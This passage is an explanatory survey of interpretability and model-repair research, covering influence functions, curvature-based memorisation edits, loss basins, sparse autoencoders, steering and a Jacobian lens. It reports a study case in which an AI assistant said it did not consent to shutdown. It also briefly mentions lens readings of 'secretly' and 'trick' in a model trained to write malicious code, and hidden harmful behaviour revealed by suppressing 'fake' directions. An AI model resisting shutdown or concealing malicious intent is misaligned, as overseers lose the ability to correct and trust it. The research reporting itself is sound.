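Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which here measures how far the network's output on example i has moved from its output before the change. For the usual losses, the first term is equivalent to training the network on its own predictions. With a negative ε, the PBRF therefore gives nearby weights that have a higher loss on z and change the other predictions as little as possible.

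Bae and colleagues removed training examples one at a time and compared the estimated change in test loss with the real one. For a small digit classifier, the estimates correlated at 0.98 with the PBRF, 0.22 with further training from the existing weights, and −0.55 with retraining from scratch. The rank correlation with retraining from scratch was 0.01, so the −0.55 probably reflects a few extreme cases. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, the three correlations were 0.81, 0.02 and 0.09. In a logistic regression, which has a single minimum, the estimates matched retraining well.

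Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining. This is a fair defence for some purposes. Someone repairing a network wants to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone, which is closer to the PBRF than to retraining. But the PBRF only describes small changes around the finished network, so the estimate may well miss an example that mattered because it helped the network form some internal mechanism early in training.

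### EK-FAC and large language models

Before 2023, the largest networks anyone had applied influence functions to had 300 million weights. The standard method solved for H⁻¹∇M by repeated approximation, which could take thousands of steps for each question, and each step took at least as much computation as a gradient. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to a network with 52 billion weights, using an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

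1. Treat each layer separately, ignoring curvature that involves weights in two layers.
2. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the layer's input a and the derivative s of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output. Assume that a and s are statistically independent. The layer's part of G then factors into two much smaller matrices, the average of aaᵀ and the average of ssᵀ.
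3. Find the principal directions of the two small matrices. Measure the curvature along each combined direction from actual gradients, instead of assuming that it is the product of the two factors' values.
4. Add λ to each of these curvatures and invert them one by one.

For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, the full block of G would have about 2.3 × 10¹⁶ entries, while the two factors together have about 300 million. Steps 1 and 2 alone are K-FAC, which researchers also use to examine the weights themselves.

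Computing gradients for the whole training corpus still takes about as much compute as training the model. Grosse and colleagues therefore searched only part of the corpus, typically 10 million sequences, and reused each training gradient for many questions. They also considered only the MLP weights.

In one of their test cases, an AI assistant replied that it did not consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential sequences only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". In the 52-billion-weight model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind. Influence was also spread across many sequences. In the eight cases they plotted, no sequence had an influence above 1, the level at which one more copy would multiply the reply's probability by about 2.7. A typical answer therefore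 seems to come from a great many examples, so there may be no single document responsible for "Bonn".

The estimates also depended strongly on word order. A sequence had almost no influence unless the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. By that pattern, "the German parliament sits in Bonn" should contribute to the error, while "Bonn is the seat of the German parliament" should contribute very little.

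Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC approximates the PBRF about as accurately as the slower standard method does. They did not test whether the PBRF matches what happens when a large model is trained on different data.

### Alternatives to inverting the curvature

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid the Hessian altogether in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. Their method samples many weight settings near the trained one by taking gradient steps with random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. At each setting, it records the loss on every training example and the score M. The estimated change in M from removing z is then

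Cov(ℓ(z; w), M(w))

where Cov is the covariance over the sampled settings. If M tends to be low wherever the loss on z is high, then z supports M, and removing it should lower M. For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the samples would scatter around 4 with a variance of ¼. The covariance of ½(w − 10)² with w is −1.5, the same as the inverse-Hessian estimate. In general, the classical formula is the leading term of the Bayesian one.

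To test the method, Kreer and colleagues retrained a small image classifier on many random subsets of its data and compared the real losses with the predicted ones. The Bayesian estimates were about as accurate as EK-FAC's, but EK-FAC was around five times faster. On the largest Pythia language models, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster, but the comparison covered only 400 training sequences and 18 questions. Such a small job favours the Bayesian method because EK-FAC takes a lot of computation to set up. The Bayesian method's accuracy on these models is unknown, because retraining them to check would have taken too much computation. On the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million weights, it was less accurate than EK-FAC in a retraining test.

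Sun and Valaee rewrite the influence function so that the computation it needs grows with the size of the dataset instead of the network. This requires a network that stays close to its linear approximation throughout training, and a matrix that grows with the dataset. Their method might suit a large network fine-tuned on a little data, but not a search through a pretraining corpus. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start from a text the model generated. They train the model briefly towards that text, and separately away from it, then look for the training samples whose loss changes most. They report better results on influence metrics than earlier methods achieved.

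The simplest alternative is keyword search. BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, needs no access to the network. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), BM25 does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

### A controlled evaluation

Most tests on language models have not established which training examples the model learned from. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tried to control this in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and removed every training sentence they could find that contained it. They trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data. If only the model trained on the full data had learned the property, they checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences.

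The study used GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. It compared three approximations: K-FAC, TrackStar (which estimates the curvature from compressed gradients) and GradSim (which ignores curvature). The study scored each training sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect counterpart.

The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the property, for the best influence method in each case.

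| Property | Share of the top ten |
| --- | --- |
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions; words like "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on a general corpus | up to 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | up to 26% |

K-FAC was best on all the grammatical properties and TrackStar was best on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest. BM25 found the "himself" sentences perfectly and tied on word order in questions, but did worse on the rest. It did poorly on facts partly because subtracting the incorrect counterpart leaves only the answer word to search for. It improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone.

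Many of the other highly ranked sentences were also relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", for instance. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities (such as Paris but not France), and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to a normalisation step that favours short texts.

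The estimates may be right even when the share is low, because the model may have learned a fact from sentences that mention only one of its entities. The filtering results give some support for this. By the reported percentages, the Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts its corpus supported. After filtering, it lost only 261 of them, although the filter removed the sentences that named both entities and many that named just one. The filter may have missed some phrasings, and the study used fairly small models and one training run per setting. Still, deleting every sentence that places the German parliament in Bonn might not remove the error.

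### Using the examples found to make a repair

To test whether the highly ranked examples matter, researchers can remove them and retrain the model. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* with models of about 67 million weights. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked the training sentences with EK-FAC and set aside those that directly showed the phenomenon. They then removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from the same starting weights.

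Removing the top-ranked training sentences for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on test sentences not used in the ranking more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena in all five models, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences selected by BM25 lowered accuracy less than removing the top-ranked ones. The effect was fairly specific, since removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, but on another phenomenon by only 0.3. Accuracy generally fell most on phenomena that the models had not learned well before the removal.

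This is good evidence that influence functions can find large groups of training sentences that affect a model's behaviour, even if they are unreliable about single examples. However, Dai and colleagues removed sentences to damage correct behaviour, and removal may not work as well for repairing errors, which may depend on training data differently. Retraining a large model is also so expensive that the approach is mostly practical for small models or for fine-tuning.

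Removing the "Bonn" sentences from the training data also does not teach a model the correct answer, "Berlin". *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) therefore compares deleting influential fine-tuning examples with giving them more weight and with rewriting their responses. It also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of reweighting or filtering the data.

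The alternative to retraining is to subtract the examples' estimated effect from the weights, by adding (1/n) H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; w\*) for each example z. Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, used this form of unlearning to make an image classifier forget one of its ten classes. They estimated the curvature from a sample of the training images. Using a representative sample instead of a random one raised their score, which combines forgetting the class with staying accurate on the others, by 2.5%. However, Bae and colleagues found that the error from treating the response as linear rises sharply as more examples are removed. The formula is therefore least accurate for large removals, such as removing a whole class or all the examples that support a widespread error.

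## What the curvature of the loss shows about the weights

Influence functions use the Hessian to trace an error back to training examples. The Hessian also shows in which directions the weights can change with little effect on the loss, and in which a small change does damage. It can also help separate weights used for many inputs from weights used for only a few.

### Steep and flat directions

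The Hessian H has one row and one column for each weight, and its entry for weights i and j is ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so a small change δ to the weights raises the loss by about

½ δᵀHδ

A direction here means a pattern of changes to all the weights at once. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature of the loss along it. *LossLens* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls these eigenvalues principal curvatures. A move of 0.1 along a steep direction with curvature 20 raises the loss by 0.1, while the same move along a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.02 raises it by only 0.0001. Trained networks typically have a few steep directions and a great many nearly flat ones.

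The Hessian depends on the correct answers. The Fisher matrix depends only on the network's own predictions:

F = average over inputs x of Σ p(c|x) s sᵀ, with s = ∇ log p(c|x)

The sum runs over the possible outputs c, and the gradient is with respect to the weights. A change δ to the weights shifts the predicted probabilities by about ½ δᵀFδ in Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). F therefore measures how much the network's behaviour changes, whether or not that behaviour was right, and computing it requires no labels. For the usual classification loss, F equals the Gauss-Newton matrix that influence functions use in place of H.

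The loss can look flat along a weight because the network is very confident. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The Fisher value of w is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

### Different weights, same function

A ReLU unit that multiplies its input by 3 and its output by 2 computes 2·max(0, 3x). With weights of 6 and 1, it would compute max(0, 6x), which is the same function. Multiplying one weight by a positive number and dividing the other by it doesn't change any output, so the 3 has no meaning on its own.

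*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calls this freedom degeneracy and describes several sources of it. In an attention head, W_O and W_V affect the output only through their product. Other sources depend on the data. If two neurons have equal activations on every training input, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so weights of 5 and 1 give the same result as 3 and 3. Similar freedom arises when the gradients passed back to a layer are linearly dependent, or when several ReLUs are active on the same inputs.

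The amount of curvature also depends on the choice of weights. Suppose a ReLU unit with input weight b and output weight a should output 6 for the input 1, with loss ½(ab − 6)². The two curvatures (the eigenvalues of the Hessian) are 13 and 0 at a = 2, b = 3, and 37 and 0 at a = 1, b = 6. Both choices give the same function and have one flat direction, but the largest eigenvalue is almost three times as large in the second. The largest eigenvalue alone is therefore a poor guide to what a network has learned.

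The local learning coefficient generalises this count. It comes from singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The coefficient is

λ = lim ε · d log V(ε)/dε as ε → 0

V shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ. The allowed width stays constant in a flat direction and shrinks like √ε in a direction where the loss is quadratic. With k quadratic directions and the rest flat, λ = k/2, so 2λ is the effective number of parameters that affect the loss. The ReLU unit has two weights but only one effective parameter, their product. The coefficient also handles cases that the Hessian misses. For the loss w⁴, the second derivative at the minimum is 0, as it would be in a flat direction, but the allowed width shrinks like ε to the power ¼, so λ =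 ¼.

Bushnaq and colleagues list three obstacles to using λ on real networks. Two settings of the weights can have the same average loss while getting different examples right. λ is defined at a minimum of the loss, which developers rarely reach in training. It is also defined in the limit as ε goes to zero, so it doesn't ignore small changes that an investigator would consider negligible. They therefore replace the training loss with the average squared distance between the changed network's outputs and the original's. This distance is zero at the original weights, so those weights are always at a minimum. They also fix ε at a small tolerance, and they call twice the resulting coefficient the effective parameter count. Nobody has a general rule for choosing the tolerance, and the choice can change the count. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the second term is larger once w exceeds 0.1, so the coefficient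 is near ¼ at a loose tolerance and near ½ at a very tight one.

### The loss kernel

A parameter count doesn't show which inputs rely on the same weights. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, measure this with a kernel. It is the covariance behind the Bayesian influence function, taken over weight settings sampled near the trained one, but for any pair of inputs:

K(z, z′) = Cov(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w))

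A high value means that the same changes to the weights raise the loss on both. Because the kernel uses a whole region of weight settings, it depends less on the particular setting that training reached. It still depends somewhat on that setting, because the sampling pulls every weight back towards its trained value with the same strength, whatever the weight's scale.

Adam and colleagues first trained a small transformer on addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks. The kernel grouped 10,000 inputs into one cluster for addition, one for division and a small extra one for divisions with a dividend of zero. Covariances between the tasks were close to zero. Theory predicts this for mechanisms that share no weights, but the researchers had not established that the mechanisms were separate. In the image classifier Inception-v1, highly correlated images often shared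 a texture, shape or layout, and a map of the images broadly followed the standard hierarchy of their labels, with animals apart from objects and dogs in their own cluster.

The kernel could help someone planning a repair choose what to test afterwards. If a question about Bonn has a high covariance with one about another capital, a change that affects one answer may well affect the other. The paper does not test this use.

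### The K-FAC factorisation

K-FAC, the first stage of the EK-FAC approximation, gives the Fisher matrix in factored form. For a weight matrix W with input a and gradient g at its output, the part of F belonging to W is approximately

F ≈ G ⊗ A, with G = average of ggᵀ and A = average of aaᵀ

G is now this small matrix, not the Gauss-Newton matrix. The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of G by the whole of A. Its eigenvalues are the products of each eigenvalue of G with each eigenvalue of A. If G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has 10 and 0.5, the four curvatures are 40, 10, 2 and 0.5. Each corresponding direction is a matrix uvᵀ with the same shape as W, where u is an eigenvector of G and v is an eigenvector of A. This component of W takes the part of the input along v and produces output along u.

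In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used these components to suppress memorised text without specifying which text. They edit a weight matrix in five steps.

1. Run the network on about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text. Record the inputs to the matrix and the gradients at its output, and average them into A and G.
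2. Find the eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of G, and the eigenvectors vⱼ and eigenvalues μⱼ of A.
3. Rewrite W in terms of the components. The amount of component (i, j) in W is Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
4. Rank the components by their curvature λᵢμⱼ, and keep the highest until they make up a chosen share of the total. In the example with curvatures 40, 10, 2 and 0.5, a share of 60% keeps only the first component, and 90% keeps the first two.
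5. Set every other Cᵢⱼ to zero and add up what remains to get the new W.

### Why memorised text lies in flat directions

Removing the flattest components seems backwards, because earlier research found that the loss on a single memorised example is unusually sharp. A network that has learned an exact sequence depends on precise weights to reproduce it, so a small change to those weights greatly increases the loss on that sequence.

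The edit uses curvature averaged over many examples, which reverses the order of memorised and shared directions. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 items, each with curvature 100 in its own direction and none in the other items' directions. The average curvature in each of those directions is 100/1,000 = 0.1. A shared direction with curvature 1 on every item averages 1, so it ranks above all the memorised directions, even though each of those has 100 times as much curvature on its own item.

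A realistic sample also contains plenty of text that the network has not memorised. If we add 999,000 items that use only the shared direction, the average curvature along that direction stays at 1, and the average along each memorised direction falls to 0.0001. The 1,000 memorised directions then make up less than a tenth of the total curvature, so an edit that keeps 60% of the total removes all of them.

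Merullo and colleagues found signs of this pattern before editing anything. At one layer of the language model OLMo-2 7B, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did, and other text activated the steepest tenth 26% more strongly than memorised text did.

### What the edit removes and what it costs

The researchers edited two of the matrices in MLP layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60% of the curvature. They tested the edited model on passages that the original could continue word for word from a 64-token prompt, and on historical quotations whose last eight tokens it could supply. They chose the layers and settings using a separate set of memorised passages and no quotations, so the quotations test whether the effect extends to material not used in making those choices. The supervised baseline, BalancedSubnet, trains a mask over individual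 weights to stop the model from reciting a given list of texts. Another comparison, SVD, drops the weakest singular directions of a matrix without using curvature. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures the damage to ordinary text.

| Model | Passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
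| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The curvature edit extends to unseen quotations much better than the supervised method. However, SVD does about as well on this model, so the table is weak evidence that curvature itself matters. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the weakest singular directions may happen to be flat ones. The curvature edit did better than SVD on the smaller OLMo-2 1B, which still recited 27.7% of quotations exactly after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit.

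The evidence from images is stronger. The team trained a vision transformer with random labels on 10% of its training images, and it could learn those labels only by memorising them. Editing its first and last MLP layers reduced the share of those images that got their memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share that got their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, though a model trained without wrong labels reached 77.2%. SVD removed as much memorisation but recovered fewer true labels (58.9%). In this case, the edit corrected errors without anyone supplying the correct labels, presumably because the model's general mechanism for recognising the images was still intact.

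The edit's effect on the language model's performance varied greatly by task. The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions with the source text provided. It kept only 74% to 86% on factual questions answered from memory, and 66% to 74% on arithmetic. On one word problem, it wrote the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original.

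Merullo and colleagues could predict roughly how well the model would do on a task from how strongly the task's text activated the flat components. It is less clear why arithmetic depends on those components. The model may have memorised sums, or it may use a precise general method that only a narrow set of inputs requires. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that the memorised text is gone, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back. When they shifted the position of the prompts, the model correctly recited an average of 13.3 tokens, up from 6.6.

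### A test with the exact Fisher matrix

*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to networks small enough to compute the exact Fisher matrix of each layer. The researchers added 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels to a standard set of photographs and trained a ResNet-20 until it classified everything correctly. When they kept only the top 45 or so Fisher directions in the first layer, accuracy stayed near its maximum on the photographs but fell below 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cut-off separated the two kinds.

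The result also depended on which data they used to compute the matrix. They trained another network with 10% of the labels changed to wrong ones. When they computed the Fisher matrix from correctly labelled images only, the top directions had little to do with the wrong labels. When they used the full training set, the separation was weaker in one of the late layers, and it broke down when they ranked directions across all layers together. This dependence is a serious limitation for repair, since someone who already knew which examples were mislabelled would have less need of the method.

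Bernstein and colleagues also studied a small transformer that had learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt, then lost much of that ability by memorising the rules in its training set. Removing flat directions from the MLP layer in its second block restored about half of the performance it had lost on new rules. Doing the same to the attention layer made the model worse. They stress that the method removes memorised items in bulk and cannot remove a chosen one, which means it could not be used to correct "Bonn" alone.

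### How far the weights can move

All of these measures describe the loss close to the trained weights, but a repair moves the weights a definite distance. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how far the weights can move before a model loses its abilities in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They added random noise to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B. Noise of typical size 0.001 per weight, which moves a model with 7 billion weights a total distance of about 84, left its scores on safety, mathematics, general knowledge and coding essentially unchanged. With more noise the scores collapsed. The coding score fell from 0.89 at 0.001 to 0.80 at 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and 0 at 0.006.

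Chen and colleagues call the region of weights where a model's scores stay unchanged a basin. The 0.5-billion-weight version of the model had no clear basin, and the 32-billion-weight version's basin was nearly twice the size of the 7-billion-weight version's. The basin is flat partly because the scoring counts each answer as either right or wrong. The model's probabilities change smoothly, so even inside the basin it may already be less sure of its answers. Chen and colleagues argue that the scoring threshold doesn't fully explain the flatness, because inside the basin the model's wording often changes while its final answer stays correct.

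By contrast, when the researchers used gradient steps to find the most damaging direction, every ability they measured failed at the smallest distance they tried. Fine-tuning falls in between. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its developer's own further-trained version behaved like random noise, but ten steps of training on harmful examples destroyed the model's safety behaviour while leaving its other abilities intact.

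Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee for any fine-tuning. If the average score under noise of size σ is p, and fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance d, then the average score under the same noise afterwards is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With their values of p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a move of 0.003 guarantees a score of 0.61, and a move of 0.01 guarantees only 0.02. Random noise of size 0.003 moves the 7-billion-weight model by about 250. The bound has to hold in the worst direction, which makes it far too loose to certify an ordinary repair. A more practical finding is that adding noise to the weights during pretraining widened the basin of a 127-million-weight model and reduced what it forgot in later fine-tuning.

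Other experiments suggest that the region around a large model's weights is more varied than a flat-bottomed basin. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added noise of size 0.005 to Qwen2.5 models and found that the share of random changes that improved a given task rose with model size. Most of these changes helped some tasks and hurt others. Selecting the best 50 of several thousand changed models and combining their answers by vote mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training, although some of the improvement came from better formatting of the answers. Noise of the same size roughly halved the coding score in Chen and colleagues' test, so the two sets of results are not fully consistent, perhaps because the tasks differ.

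Distance alone is also a poor measure of whether a change to the weights has worked. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares two changes to a 14-billion-weight model, an unlearning edit that moved the weights by 443 and random noise that moved them by 404. Accuracy with the noise was still 0.562, compared with 0.668 in the original model, so the noise had not removed the knowledge.

### Writing a repair into flat directions

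A large model therefore has plenty of room for a repair, as long as the repair avoids the steep directions. A plain gradient step doesn't avoid them, because it is computed only from the faulty case. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) first uses K-FAC to measure curvature on a reference set that represents the abilities to preserve. At each step of the repair, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along steep directions.

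Suppose the repair's gradient is 3 along a direction with curvature 50 and 4 along one with curvature 0.1. A full step of size 0.1 lowers the loss on the faulty case by about 0.1 × (9 + 16) = 2.5, but raises the reference loss by about 2.26. Stepping only along the low-curvature direction lowers the loss on the faulty case by 1.6, which is 64% of the full step's reduction, and raises the reference loss by 0.008, which is less than 1% of the full step's increase.

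In tests on language models with up to 8 billion weights, Ikram and colleagues kept the average loss of ability below 1%, and a high proportion of the edits succeeded. They had to compute the curvature only once, and 3,000 edits then took six minutes on a single graphics processor.

However, Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that a model stores its rarer facts in flat directions. Adding a repair there is milder than deleting those directions, but it could still disturb facts that the reference set doesn't cover, and general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning might not reveal the damage. Someone who used this method to replace "Bonn" with "Berlin" should therefore include obscure facts in the reference set and test other obscure facts afterwards.

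## Splitting activations and weights into readable parts

Curvature can rank directions in the weights by how much the loss depends on them, but it does not show what any direction does. Someone who wants to replace "Bonn" without changing other facts about Germany needs parts that each have one recognisable function. Early research looked for such parts by studying neurons one at a time. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) attribute the failure of that approach to superposition and polysemantic neurons. In the five-feature pentagon, for instance, each of the two dimensions changes with at least four features, so neither represents a single feature.

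### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for the overlapping directions instead. It is a small extra network that an investigator trains on activations from the network under study. From an activation vector a, it computes a long list of strengths f, then tries to rebuild a from them:

f = ReLU(Ea + b), â = Df + c

The columns of D have length 1 and are the candidate feature directions. There are usually many more of them than a has dimensions. Training minimises the average of

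‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest strengths.

Suppose an activation of length 1 lies exactly along one of the pentagon's directions. The autoencoder could rebuild it from that direction alone at strength 1, for a penalty of λ, or from the two neighbouring directions at strength 1.62 each, for a penalty of 3.24λ. The penalty therefore favours the true direction, but it also shortens the rebuilt activation. With λ = 0.2, the loss at strength f is (1 − f)² + 0.2f, which is lowest at f = 0.9, so the rebuilt activation is 10% too short.

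Transcoders, which replace MLP layers in attribution graphs, use the same kind of penalty but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. Each feature therefore reads one direction and writes another. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also write to later layers.

The penalty has a side effect called feature splitting. Suppose the activation for a German city is the sum of a "city" direction and a perpendicular "German" direction, each of length 1. Rebuilding it from those two features incurs a penalty of 2λ, but a single "German city" feature along the diagonal incurs only 1.41λ. If the dictionary has spare features, training tends to replace the broad "city" feature with one narrow feature per country. Someone who then edited what looked like the "city" feature might leave German cities unaffected.

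While developing a way to split up the weights of a small language model, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on that model. Nearly all the features were in use at both sizes, and a geometric check indicated that the larger transcoder's extra features were fragments of broader features rather than new ones. This weakens one argument for superposition in real networks, which is that autoencoders find thousands of interpretable directions, as superposition predicts. The number they find depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the network.

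Reconstruction error is also a serious problem. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a result for GPT-4 in which replacing a single layer's activations with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature autoencoder raised the model's loss to the level it had reached after 10% of its training compute. If a mistake by the model depended on the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, it would not show up in any feature.

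### Testing a part by acting on it

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at texts that activate it, and the label may be wrong. They can test the label by changing the activation h along the feature's direction v, where v has length 1. Ablation removes the feature by replacing h with h − (v·h)v. Steering adds more of it by replacing h with h + αv, where α is positive, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. If adding a supposed "flattery" direction makes answers more flattering, and removing it makes them franker, the direction has at least some of the effect its label implies.

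A steering vector can also come directly from examples. DiffMean takes the average activation on texts that show a behaviour and subtracts the average on texts that do not. RePS trains the vector instead. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with asking for the behaviour in the prompt. Its benchmark, SteerEval, sets goals at three levels of detail. For example, an answer should express autonomy, express it through self-directed choices, or contain the word "self-authored". Another model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 4, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The table shows the harmonic mean of these scores, which is low if any one of them is low, for personality goals on Gemma-2-9B.

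| Method | General aim | Manner | Exact wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.10 | 3.27 | 3.47 |
| DiffMean | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Steering matched prompting on the broader goals but did worse when the goal was a particular word. RePS did even worse at exact wording on the other two models, scoring below 0.9 for personality. Across all goals on Gemma, the plain prompt scored 3.10, RePS 2.56 and DiffMean 1.98. The comparison did not include fine-tuning.

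Part of the reason may be that these methods apply the same steering strength to every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They trained a model to imitate this by choosing a steering strength for each token, and it beat earlier steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on two of them. A prompt is still simpler for everyday control of a model. Steering is more useful as an experiment, because it tests a specific claim about what a direction does.

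### Representations a model can put into words

An autoencoder's features come without names. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes the Jacobian lens, a method that starts with names, using the tokens in the model's vocabulary. For each token, it computes a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text.

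1. Run the model on a prompt and choose a layer and a position. Compute the derivatives of the final residual stream, at that position and all later ones, with respect to the stream at the chosen layer and position. These derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for the layer.
3. For a token whose score the model reads off along the direction u, compute v = Jᵀu.

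*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that, to first order, v is the steering direction that raises the token's score fastest on average. A derivative from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to use a word with the effects of that particular prompt, and averaging over prompts removes most of those effects. To read an activation, an investigator lists the tokens whose directions match it best.

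In one test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither number appeared in the output. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the soccer component of the activation with a rugby one, the model answered "Rugby".

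The researchers then asked whether these directions matter more than others that carry the same concept. They took a vector for each concept from the model's activations and split it into a combination of 16 lens directions, which typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. They repeated the swapping test with each piece, scaled to equal size. Swapping the lens piece moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for the pure lens directions. When they also stopped later layers from writing the concept back into the lens directions, swapping the remainder had no effect.

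This is strong causal evidence about what the model can report, but the lens covers only a small part of what the model computes. Combinations of lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. In one experiment, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective and continued it with one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question asked for the part of speech. The model had used the grammatical property without representing it in the form that the lens detects, and the lens could miss an error for the same reason.

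The lens may be more useful for examining unwanted dispositions. It showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model that Anthropic had trained to write malicious code. In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing the directions for such words could bring out harmful behaviour that otherwise stayed hidden. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations too, and ablating the lens directions for the new ethical concepts largely reversed the improvement.

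There are more lens directions than dimensions, but only because the method creates one for every token. The finding that no more than about 25 of them are meaningfully active at once is more informative about superposition, which depends on most features being inactive most of the time. The lens misses concepts that take more than one token to name, and it is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The main results come from Anthropic's own models, though *J-Space*, an independent explainer, works through a small example on an open model.

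### Splitting the weights

Steering has to be repeated every time the model runs. A lasting repair changes the weights, but a list of features doesn't show which weights produce or use those features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly notes that feature analysis describes activation vectors in isolation, while many behaviours come from components working together across layers.

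Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. It assumes that a network does not use all its weights on every input. For example, if a ReLU outputs 0, the weights leading out of it do not affect the network's output for that input. The method aims to find parts that add up to the original weights, where only a few are needed for each input and the rest can be removed without changing the output.

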